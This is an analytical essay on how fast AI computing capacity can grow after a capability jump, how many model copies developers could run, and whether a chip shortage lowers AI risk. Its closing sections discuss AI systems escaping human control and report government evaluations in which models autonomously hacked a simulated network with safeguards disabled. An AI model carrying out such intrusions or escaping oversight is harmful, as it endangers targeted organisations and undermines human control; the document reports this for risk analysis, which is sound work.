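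The largest AI data centers go from empty land to first operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch estimates that typical projects of that size take one to two years. Full capacity comes later, because builders open these sites in phases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecasts the first phase of Meta's Hyperion site for January 2028, while an earlier Epoch estimate put the whole 1.5-gigawatt cluster in late 2029 or 2030.

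The largest sites open within two years even though the average wait for power is four. This is partly because Epoch counts from when it sees land clearing or construction, and the owner may have asked for electricity long before. Another reason is that builders are putting many of the biggest American sites in the Midwest and South, where power is easier to get, gas is plentiful and there are fewer rules, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. These sites can be far from their users because a model takes much longer to write an answer than the network takes to deliver it.

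Wider surveys suggest that construction time depends more on the building method than on the company. SynMax's *Data center construction trends* used satellite images to follow 138 projects due to open in 2025. Meta had the fastest project, but its 11 projects took longer on average than the industry as a whole. SynMax treated one group of Meta's projects as outliers because of their specialized use and higher operational risk, so Meta may have gained some of the speed by accepting lower reliability.

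Building another Colossus in 122 days would also add little to the world's AI computing capacity today. The first 100,000 H100s in Colossus equal about 0.6% of the AI chips operating at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, twenty times the capacity of those first 100,000.

### Are chips or electricity scarcer?

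Getting electricity is usually the slowest part of building a single new site. Growth in the world's total computing capacity over the next year is probably limited more by the supply of chips, especially their memory. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), chip production can grow only as fast as its slowest link, which in late 2025 was perhaps high-bandwidth memory. Martin reported in September 2026 that memory was the biggest constraint Nvidia had cited. But when analysts asked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to rank the bottlenecks, he wouldn't pick one and said the entire supply chain was "challenged", according to SiliconANGLE.

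In at least some places, chips are a tighter limit than electricity. Nvidia can't fill its orders, rents for the newest chips have risen sharply, and large customers had Vera Rubin running within a month. If electricity were the tighter limit everywhere, chips would be piling up in warehouses and buyers would be in no hurry to order more. Some chips may well be sitting unplugged, and outsiders would have trouble spotting them, but there can't be enough of them to relieve the shortage.

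Electricity supply could soon limit how fast computing capacity grows. The AI chips that existed in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if total computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, electricity use grows about 1.9-fold (2.6/1.4). At that rate, data centers would need roughly 9 more gigawatts in the first year and another 16 in the next, and utilities are much slower to expand than chip factories.

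### Capacity that is already on order

A developer that released a far better model tomorrow would still receive everything it and its suppliers had already ordered. These orders are very large. In August, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs, according to CIO Dive. Even if each were only as powerful as an H100, together they would equal an eighth of all the AI computing power operating at the end of 2025.

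Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had risen to $540 billion. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates for AI hardware, and they are easy to confuse because they measure different things.

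| What Epoch measures | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold in each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all chips sold so far | 3.3-fold | Average since 2022 |
| Computing power of all chips sold so far, in 8-bit arithmetic | 2.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |
| Amount of agent work that all those chips could do | 4.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |

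Quarterly sales count newly added chips, and the total counts all the chips accumulated so far. According to Epoch AI, sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips. The total was still small then, so it grew very fast too. Once sales growth settles at 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total gradually slows to the same rate. This seems to be happening. The total has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it tripled in 2025, and the latest growth figure is 2.6-fold.

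Capacity for agents grew faster because newer chips have more and faster memory, which helps most with the long inputs that agents process. On average, each unit of computing power could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This estimate assumes that owners use all their hardware for agents, but they also use it for training, research and cheap chatbots.

Sales growth may have slowed a little further, but Epoch found no statistically significant decline. Any slowdown may also reflect buyers waiting for the next generation of chips. Epoch's figures end in July, before Nvidia had booked any revenue from Vera Rubin. Nvidia booked $20 billion from it in the following quarter.

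If growth doesn't slow further, a 2.6-fold yearly increase in computing power works out to 27% every three months. More than 60% of the computing power that existed in mid-2026 came from chips less than a year old. A developer that needs capacity might therefore do better to buy chips that are about to be delivered than to try to get older ones from their current users. Suppose it has 10% of the world's computing power and secures a quarter of the next three months' deliveries on top of its own orders. Those extra chips alone would enlarge its fleet by about two thirds. But most of the deliveries already have buyers, so the developer would have to outbid them, and doing so wouldn't add to the world's total computing power.

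### Nvidia's shortfall

At NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in the fiscal year that ends in early 2028, and called this "a supply-constrained outlook". Customers' forecasts implied that it would double. Martin put the difference at more than $100 billion.

Analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to be about $411 billion in the current fiscal year. Customer demand would have doubled that to $822 billion, but Nvidia expected to grow only 70%, to $699 billion, about $123 billion less than customers wanted. In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast to about 75%. If demand hadn't changed, that would reduce the gap to about $103 billion, and customers would still want 14% more than they could get.

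The 14% gap may be an overestimate, because buyers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need. But customers made those forecasts without knowing about any future capability jump. If a jump created demand for another 50%, Nvidia would have no spare supply to meet it. Huang said in August that the constraints would last at least through the end of that fiscal year, in early 2028. Kress gave the same date for the gap between supply and demand, according to Manufacturing Dive.

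If a company ordered more chips because of a jump, Nvidia would have to turn the order down, put it at the back of the line, or fill it with chips that another customer was expecting. This constraint matters more for such an order than the 23 weeks a chip spends in production. Other designers also have little room for extra orders, since they use the same memory makers and packaging lines. williamdavid reports in *The AI Hardware Primer* that TSMC's packaging capacity is fully booked through 2027. He writes a personal newsletter, so his report is weaker evidence than Nvidia's own guidance, but the two are consistent.

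AI chip designers could not have doubled their output at short notice in 2025 by taking over production lines that served other industries. They could easily have outbid the makers of phones and laptops for logic dies. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's most advanced logic production that year, according to Epoch AI. But they used over 90% of the packaging capacity and of the high-bandwidth memory, so taking all the rest would have let them make at most about 11% more chips of the same kinds.

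### If the jump came today

Suppose a developer releases a far more capable model on December 5, 2026, and everyone orders more hardware the same day. The table separates the computing capacity that earlier orders would add from the capacity that the new orders could add. It assumes the latest growth rate holds for a year.

| Date | From orders placed before the jump | From orders placed because of it |
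|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | About 27% more computing power worldwide | Servers that sellers have in stock, and chips that other buyers give up |
| December 2027 | About 2.6 times today's computing power | A few percent more chips at best; some quick conversions of existing buildings |
| December 2029 | Perhaps 8 to 18 times today's computing power, including routine orders that companies haven't placed yet | New data centers, more packaging and memory lines, and extra output from upgraded chip factories |

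The range for 2029 corresponds to growth of 2-fold to 2.6-fold a year. By then the two columns would be hard to tell apart, because nobody could know which orders companies would have placed anyway.

Some projects started on the day of the jump would still be unfinished in December 2029. A site that requested a grid connection that day would get it at the end of 2030 if it waited the average four years. A chip factory whose planning began that day would open around 2031.

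The importance of these delays depends on the size of the jump. Under the rough formula from the 2026 launches, a model that arrives three months ahead of the trend raises demand 1.8-fold. If demand then stayed level and the available hardware grew 2.6-fold a year, supply would catch up in a little over seven months. If capacity for agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, supply would catch up in less than five months. An emergency order takes seven to nine months even without a queue, so for a jump of this size the extra chips would arrive after the shortage had ended.

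A model that came a year early would raise demand tenfold. At the same growth rates, supply would take between 18 and 29 months to catch up. New orders could shorten the later part of the shortage but would do little to relieve it in the first year. If demand kept rising after the jump, as it probably would, all these periods would be longer.

These are worldwide averages, and one developer's deliveries can vary much more from quarter to quarter. The total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, with about 65% more chips and a shift toward more powerful ones. A developer that released a new model just before such a delivery might hardly notice a shortage, but it could face a serious one if the delivery had just been delayed by a quarter.

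Premise 4 is right about new orders, since a developer can't end a shortage within a few months by placing them. But it is misleading about new capacity, because the world's computing power more than doubles every year even without an emergency.

### Can money and urgency shorten the wait?

Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to lead times, because larger projects need first their own data centers, then their own power plants and finally new chip factories. But it noted that xAI had shown a determined company could beat the usual schedule by a wide margin. Epoch thought a government could also speed up construction through massive spending, as in the Manhattan Project, and that companies could apply for permits before they had funding. It still expected lead times to grow with scale, though perhaps by only four months for each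 tenfold increase, and admitted that it had little evidence on how much spending can shorten them.

There is more evidence now, and it varies widely by stage. Construction has responded best. Besides the example of Colossus, the largest sites still generally open within two years, even though they are now many times bigger than those of 2024. Installation has also sped up, with cloud companies halving the time they needed from one generation of Nvidia systems to the next. Faster construction and installation help most when the chips are already available, which at the moment they usually aren't.

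Packaging capacity grew quickly at first, but its growth has slowed. According to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI, TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and expected to reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. Using the midpoint of each range, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and was expected to grow 1.4-fold in 2026. TSMC is still adding lines rapidly, but each one adds a smaller percentage to its total capacity. It also needs time to get a new line working properly.

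Spending on high-bandwidth memory has increased supply less than the sales figures suggest. The market roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but much of the extra money since then seems to have gone into higher prices. In August, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions", said that the increases had exceeded Nvidia's expectations, and expected prices to rise further next year. Even a buyer as rich as Nvidia is paying much more and still can't get enough, so memory makers are probably close to the most they can produce for now.

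Nvidia's forecasts give a rough measure of how much more the whole supply chain can produce when demand is urgent. In August, Huang said the company would have to "work hard to get more capacity". Three months later, it had raised its expected growth for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%, which raises forecast revenue by about 3%. After a quarter of pressing its suppliers, the industry's most valuable customer expected to have only slightly more to sell. Some of that increase may reflect higher prices or a cautious forecast in August rather than extra supply.

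Grid connections have hardly sped up, judging by the four-year average. Companies get around the wait by moving to regions with spare power or by generating their own, as xAI did. This works less well when many companies do it, because they compete for the same gas turbines and well-connected sites.

Chip production takes the longest to expand. Epoch estimates that upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, partly because machines from the Dutch company ASML take 12 to 18 months to arrive. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that ASML would be the main limit on AI computing by 2030.

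## How many copies could run at first, and how fast would the number rise?

Orders placed after a jump take at least seven months to become running servers, so a developer has to launch a new model on chips it already has or will soon receive. The number of copies it can run is

copies = available capacity ÷ capacity per copy.

Both quantities can be measured in tokens per second or arithmetic operations per second. Published estimates range from tens of thousands to billions of copies, because people disagree about both quantities and about what counts as one copy.

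### The older estimates

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made one of the simplest estimates soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He assumed that OpenAI would run copies of the model on the chips that had trained it. Training took about 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, so the chips could do 3 × 10^18 operations a second. Producing a token takes about two operations for each of the model's weights. Davidson put GPT-4 at 500 billion weights, or 10^12 operations per token, so the chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second per copy, a generous estimate of how fast a person thinks, speaks and writes, they could run 300,000 copies at once.

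Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, and writing takes two, so the number of weights cancels out:

tokens written per second = 3 × training tokens ÷ training time in seconds.

By the usual rule of 20 training tokens per weight, GPT-4 would have needed 10 trillion training tokens. Since 115 days is about 10 million seconds, this gives Davidson's figure of 3 million tokens per second. Davidson expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. This forecast assumed that each generation would have ten times the weights and ten times the training text, though only the extra text raises the number of copies.

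In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom used measured speeds to estimate that about a million copies of a model could run on the cluster used to train it. An H100 GPU could generate about 2,000 tokens a second with a Llama 3 model that Meta had trained on 24,000 GPUs. If each copy generated 40 tokens a second, the training cluster could run 1.2 million copies.

Holden Karnofsky got a far larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumed that a human-level AI would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run, figures loosely based on a report that used the human brain as a guide. The computing used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. A cluster that finished the training in 100 days could do 3.65 times as much computing in a year, so it could run over a billion copies at once. Both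 estimates depend on a training run more than 30,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used prices to estimate how many people's thinking AI could match by 2027. He expected fleets equal to tens of millions of A100s, an older Nvidia chip, by then, at about $1 an hour per chip. GPT-4 Turbo cost $0.03 per thousand tokens, so $1, the price of an hour on one chip, bought about 33,000 tokens. At that rate, the fleet could write roughly a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner assumed a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. The fleet would then match nearly 200 million people, or 100 million if half the chips ran experiments.

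*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats Amodei's 2024 definition of "powerful AI". Under that definition, the resources used to train the model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If a copy working at 10 times human speed counts as 10 people, and one at 100 times as 100, even one million copies would equal 10 million to 100 million people.

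| Estimate | Available capacity | Capacity per copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 3 million tokens per second | 10 tokens per second | 300,000 copies of GPT-4 |
| devrandom | 48 million tokens per second | 40 tokens per second | 1.2 million copies |
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes | 3 × 10^22 operations per second for a year | 10^14 operations per second | About 300 million copies |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | About 280 million tokens per second | 1.7 tokens per second | Nearly 200 million human equivalents |
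| Amodei | The training cluster | Not given | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |

The forum post that Steven Byrnes criticized for leaving out other companies' chips used several estimation methods. Most of its results fell between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human equivalents. The average over all methods and years was 2.8 billion, but removing the ten highest and ten lowest figures reduced it to 61 million. The average isn't much use for planning because a few outliers can change it by a factor of 46.

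### How the assumptions have held up

Davidson expected GPT-5 to need 10 trillion operations per token, ten times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that the real GPT-5 needs 100 billion to 600 billion, which is less than the 1 trillion Davidson assumed for GPT-4. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI's inference fleet could produce around 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. At 10 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 22 million copies, seven times as many as Davidson expected for GPT-5. His number is lower partly because he counted only the training cluster.

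Aschenbrenner's hardware forecast looks about right. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were equivalent to more than 5 million A100s, since an H100 has roughly three times the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet quadrupled in each of the two years before that. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to the equivalent of about 20 million A100s.

So far, he has also been right that the best models' price per token would stay in the same range. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.2 costs $40. His assumption that 100 tokens a minute can replace a person has held up much worse, and it affects the result more than his other assumptions do.

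### How many tokens the world's chips can write

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes the study by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that produced the earlier estimate of how much text the world's chips could generate with Kimi K2.6. The estimate covers the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips in 48,000 racks, which have roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

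A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the input, and the chips can process all the input tokens at once. They load the weights from memory only once, which takes about a millisecond, but the calculations take another millisecond for each copy that has 8,000 tokens to read. The speed of calculation therefore limits how fast the copies can read.

When a model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to move the weights and every copy's store again for each new token. Moving this data takes much longer than the calculations unless a great many copies share the rack, so memory speed usually limits how fast the copies can write.

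An operator can run the two stages at the same time, using the idle processors to read the next group's input while the memory is busy with the current group's writing. Most large providers probably also use a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all in one pass. Epoch AI estimated that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when memory is the bottleneck.

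In theory, a rack of the older Blackwell type could generate a little over 600,000 tokens a second with short inputs. To estimate real performance, Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. The model fit best when it assumed that chips reached 65% of their top calculating speed and 30% of their top memory speed, and lost 5 milliseconds per token to delays. With those limits, the estimate for a rack fell to 400,000 tokens a second. Even the largest tests used much less than a full rack, so this figure is partly an extrapolation.

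The next table converts the results into a number of streams, each producing 35 tokens a second. Epoch AI chose that speed as roughly the slowest that users would accept. The last column is for a developer with a tenth of the chips and a model that needs ten times as much computing power to run.

| Input and output per request | Output from all Blackwell chips | Streams worldwide | Streams for the developer |
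|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second | 570 million | 5.7 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second | 170 million | 1.7 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 tokens | 500 million tokens per second | 14 million | 140,000 |

The largest number in the table implies about 12,000 copies on each rack, far more than the 870 beyond which each added copy slows down the rest. The number of copies therefore depends partly on how slowly the operator is willing to run them, so tokens per second are a better measure of capacity.

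The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI treated every request as new, so in that row the chips read 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write. An agent usually works in many steps on the same material, and an operator can keep its store of intermediate results in memory between steps. At this length, a rack of the older Blackwell type has room for about 3,000 such stores.

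### One developer's share

A tenth of the chips is close to Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, although OpenAI needed about half of its chips for research. If the world's capacity has grown 3.4-fold since then, a developer that still has a tenth of it and uses half of that share for customers could run about 1.7 times as many streams as the table shows, plus some more on its older chips.

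The factor of ten for running costs fits current prices. In May, Kimi K2.6 sold for $4 per million output tokens, a tenth of Fable 5.2's current price. Epoch AI guessed that Kimi sells for about what it costs to run, while OpenAI charges about twice its costs. If Anthropic's margin is like OpenAI's, Fable 5.2 costs only about five times as much to run as Kimi K2.6, and Mythos Preview, which sold for $125, cost about 16 times as much to run.

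These figures are all for identical copies, which can share one set of weights on each rack. A commenter on devrandom's post expected specialized models to outperform a million clones, but fully separate models need separate weights, and the older type of Blackwell rack has room for only about 26 complete sets of Kimi's. Developers can save most of that space by storing small adjustments to a shared model, though a fleet of very different specialists would still be smaller than a fleet of clones.

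### Why a stream is not a worker

A stream running nonstop produces about 3 million tokens a day. Epoch AI compared that with a person's workday in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. By that measure, one stream would equal nearly 13 people.

The second measure is how many tokens an AI needs to do a person's work. METR, an organization that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long people take on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour workday. By this measure, one stream does the work of 0.4 to 4 people.

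The developer in the table could generate about 5.2 trillion tokens a day with medium-length inputs. That is equivalent to 22 million workers if tokens are converted at the speed of human thought, or between 650,000 and 6.5 million if the conversion is based on METR's tasks. Using METR's tasks also lowers Aschenbrenner's estimate for a trillion tokens an hour, from nearly 200 million human equivalents to between 1 million and 10 million. He and Epoch disagree much less about the hardware than about how many tokens a model must write to do an hour's work.

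Epoch AI combined the two measures and estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" in 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to 300 million. Even the low end of that interval is far above the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies, many of whom aren't researchers. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000 digital workers.

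Copies count as workers only on tasks that the model can do. GPT-5 couldn't do most people's whole jobs, however many copies OpenAI ran. Copies also wait for programs to finish, experiments to produce results and people to answer questions. Other copies can use the chips in the meantime, but that doesn't shorten the wait.

Developers can run fewer copies at higher speed. Situational Awareness cites a calculation in which an operator can replace k³ copies with one copy that is k² times as fast. With k = 5, one copy working 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, so total output falls to a fifth. This may be worthwhile for a long chain of reasoning that can't be split up, but it makes little sense for a million separate customer requests.

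### Models that think longer

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, writes in a GovAI report that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, only 1% as many tasks can run at first. He adds that the same chips could instead run as many copies as before at a hundredth of the speed. Both choices give the same number of human workdays per day. If Amodei's geniuses needed 100 times as much thinking and their number stayed the same, they would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

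In the example above, a developer whose models generate 5.2 trillion tokens a day gets 650,000 workdays of labor if an hour of human work takes a million tokens, but only 6,500 if the new model needs 100 million. At Fable 5.2's price, that increase would raise the cost of an hour's work from $40 to $4,000, more than almost any employee costs. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 did an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer.

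The reduction doesn't have to apply to every task. GovAI notes that a developer can use 1,000 times as much computing power on a hard mathematical problem as on a simple question. A larger model, by contrast, needs more computing power for every task. A model that needs long thought only for difficult research might still run in large numbers as an office assistant. But people who worry about AI speeding up its own development are mostly interested in the difficult research.

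Developers can also eventually make long thinking unnecessary by training a new model to give quickly the answers that the old one reached slowly. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, an early example, repeatedly searched through possible moves during training and learned to predict what the search would find. The finished network played at about the level of a human professional without searching, though it was far stronger with search. If this works as well for language models, the number of copies could recover quickly, though they would be somewhat less capable.

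### How much would people use?

Epoch AI compared its estimate of supply with several rough indicators of demand. Google was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, probably counting both input and output. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, about 130 million of these would be output. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together were serving about 5 billion tokens a second. The Blackwell chips alone could have served all of this demand with a model like Kimi K2.6 if inputs were short or medium-length. The world as a whole was not short of capacity at the end of 2025, even if some companies were.

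Demand for tokens could rise quickly if more software engineers used AI heavily. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, some of Apple's engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to about a million output tokens per person per day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and roughly 47% of them used AI daily in mid-2025. If all of these daily users matched Meta's or Apple's usage, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

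With the longest inputs, the upper figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips could generate. This is an extreme case because Apple's $300 is a spending limit, not an average. But a much better programming model could make spending that much worthwhile for many more engineers. By the rough formula from the 2026 launches, an eightfold rise in demand corresponds to a model that arrives almost eleven months ahead of the trend.

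### Closing an eightfold gap

Suppose that demand jumps to G times a developer's capacity. The developer immediately multiplies the share of its chips that serve customers by s. After that, hardware multiplies its capacity by g each year, better software multiplies it by e, and demand grows by a factor of d. The gap closes after

ln(G/s) ÷ (ln g + ln e − ln d) years.

If demand stays at eight times initial capacity and hardware grows 3.4-fold a year, the developer catches up in about 20 months. If it also doubles the serving share on the first day, the time falls to about 14 months. If software improvements then triple each chip's output every year, which is an assumed rate, it falls to about 7 months.

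A developer that starts with its chips split evenly between research and serving customers would use up all its research chips this way, including those for experiments on more efficient software. The 7-month figure is therefore optimistic for that developer. It is more realistic for one that starts with 30% of its chips serving customers, because doubling that share would still leave 40% for research.

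But demand would probably keep growing, perhaps by the tenfold a year that Epoch AI's indicators suggest.

| Developer's response | Demand stays fixed | Demand doubles yearly | Demand grows fivefold yearly | Demand grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware growth only | 20 months | 47 months | Gap keeps growing | Gap keeps growing |
| Serving share also doubles | 14 months | 31 months | Gap keeps growing | Gap keeps growing |
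| Software also improves threefold a year | 7 months | 10 months | 23 months | About 70 years |

The formula gives 70 years when capacity grows 10.2-fold a year and demand grows tenfold. This is not a forecast, because neither rate could last more than a few years. The result shows that the length of a shortage depends mostly on the difference between the two growth rates, and nobody knows either rate well.

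Tenfold probably overstates the growth in the computing power that customers need. The figures from Google and Exponential View count tokens that companies processed, so capacity must have kept up. If hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold in the same period, the other factor of about three came from more efficient software, smaller models, shorter inputs, or chips that had been idle or doing something else. A threefold yearly gain from software and smaller models therefore seems plausible. But cheaper serving also creates some of the demand, since many of the extra tokens may have come from cheap models that customers wouldn't have used at higher prices.

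The number of copies can rise even while the shortage gets worse. Hardware growth alone doubles the number of copies about every seven months, and a threefold yearly software gain shortens that to three and a half months. The developer with 1.7 million streams at launch would have 5.8 million a year later from hardware alone, or 17 million, ten times the launch number, with the software gain.

### How fast serving costs have fallen

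Prices give a rough idea of how realistic the threefold gain is. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4o came out in May 2024 at a quarter to a sixth of the price GPT-4 had launched at 14 months earlier, a fall by a factor of 3.3 to 4.6 a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2, which was about a year older. Both newer models were also better than the ones they replaced.

Other comparisons give faster declines. Situational Awareness notes that Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price after roughly a year. The same essay mentions that the cost of reaching a given score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems, fell nearly a thousandfold over two years, or more than thirtyfold a year. More recently, the price of Anthropic's top class of models fell from $125 to $40 in seven months, a factor of about three.

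The results differ so much partly because the comparisons hold different things constant. A small model can match a larger one on a single test much sooner than it can replace the larger one in general use. A developer with a capacity shortage needs to do everything customers want from the new model with less computing capacity, so the slower declines are probably the better guide.

Part of the fall in prices also comes from better chips, which are already included in the 3.4-fold growth in hardware capacity. Epoch AI estimates that chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Removing that improvement lowers the GPT-4o figure to a factor of between 2.5 and 3.6 a year, close to the assumed threefold gain. Newer chips may have helped inference more than this average, in which case software contributed less.

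Software might improve much faster after a large jump in capability, because the new model could do the research itself. Situational Awareness predicts that automated researchers would first look for a tenfold or hundredfold speedup, since a few hundred human researchers found roughly a tenfold speedup in a year. If the automated researchers found a tenfold gain in three months, the eightfold gap would close in about ten weeks, assuming the serving share and demand stayed fixed. However, they would need chips for their experiments, and Situational Awareness identifies this need as the most important bottleneck.

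Competitors would add copies too. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026. If that gap held after a jump, other companies could run a comparable model on their own chips within months. The number of copies worldwide could then rise several-fold even if the first developer added no chips.

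## Does a temporary shortage of capacity make dangerous AI less dangerous?

A chip shortage could reduce the danger, although nobody plans one as a safety measure or controls when it starts or ends. While it lasts, fewer copies of the new model are running, so they do less overall, whether useful or harmful. If the developer raises prices, many businesses will also keep their present staff and software for longer.

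Toby Ord makes the fullest case that a temporary shortage of capacity would reduce the danger in his GovAI report. If the first human-level systems cost too much for wide use, governments could see them demonstrated and researchers could study them before the systems changed the economy. Ord also thinks thieves would gain less from stealing a model's weights. They would avoid the cost of training the model but still have to pay to run it, so the theft would save little if running costs made up most of the total. High running costs would also slow the spread of a model that anyone can download for free, if each user needed a lot of chips.

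The safety benefits of a shortage depend on its cause. High running costs hold back everyone, including thieves and rival governments. But if the developer ordered too few chips, someone who copies the weights to a data center with spare capacity can still run the model.

Another commenter in the forum discussion with Steven Byrnes suggested that the first AI able to transform the economy might need every available technique and a huge amount of computing power, perhaps with millions of copies working together. If so, a shortage would delay the capability itself as well as its spread.

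### What people would have to do with the time

Byrnes doubted that anything that happens while the AI runs only on its developer's chips would change what comes afterward. He expected the developer to spend that time running tests, doing research, making money and holding serious meetings with officials, but not to make the world safe from later AI systems that escape human control. He thought that would be extremely hard even with millions of cooperative copies of the AI. A shortage would also leave the developer with fewer copies for that work.

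By Byrnes's standard, a delay is valuable only if somebody uses it to finish something that lasts. Looking for faults in the new model is the easiest way to use the time, since it takes few chips. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it expanded its tests of safeguards and security controls. But a developer can get time for such work without a shortage by postponing the launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

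Repairing software takes time because somebody has to install each fix on every affected computer. Anthropic chose the organizations in Project Glasswing to get Mythos Preview about two months before the public got a model of the same class. In an ordinary shortage, the chips go to whoever pays most or signs up first, and defenders who have to wait like everyone else gain nothing from the delay.

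New laws take even longer. By the earlier estimates, a model that arrives three months ahead of the trend would be scarce for about five to seven months, and legislators seldom write, pass and begin to enforce a law in that time. A model that arrives a year early would be scarce for 18 to 29 months, which might be long enough. However, politicians respond to what they and their voters have seen, and most people can't use the new model during a shortage.

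Meanwhile, other models keep improving. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Newer models have since beaten the February projection too. Even at the February rate, the length grows 2.8-fold during a seven-month shortage, so defenders who prepare only for the model they know about will face a much stronger one by the end.

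Developers probably won't slow down to allow time for the preparations. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that the company will voluntarily give outside evaluators access, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

### Harms that need few copies

Some harms need so little computing power that no realistic shortage would prevent them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The network had stronger defenses than the one AISI used in April, and AISI had not planted a way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

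GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429.

The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test still shows that this kind of hacking takes very little computing power once a model is capable of it, but it doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

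At Fable 5.2's price, $168 buys 4.2 million output tokens. The example developer, with a tenth of the world's Blackwell chips, could generate 5.2 trillion a day, more than a million times as many. If a shortage raised the price a hundredfold, the attempt would cost $16,800, which a criminal group hoping for a large ransom could still afford.

In his report, Ord accepts that expensive inference gives little protection here. Someone who wants help with only a few tasks, such as getting chemical or biological weapons, doesn't need to run a model at scale. If longer thinking improves the answers, that person can also spend heavily on those tasks, and more models become good enough to be dangerous.

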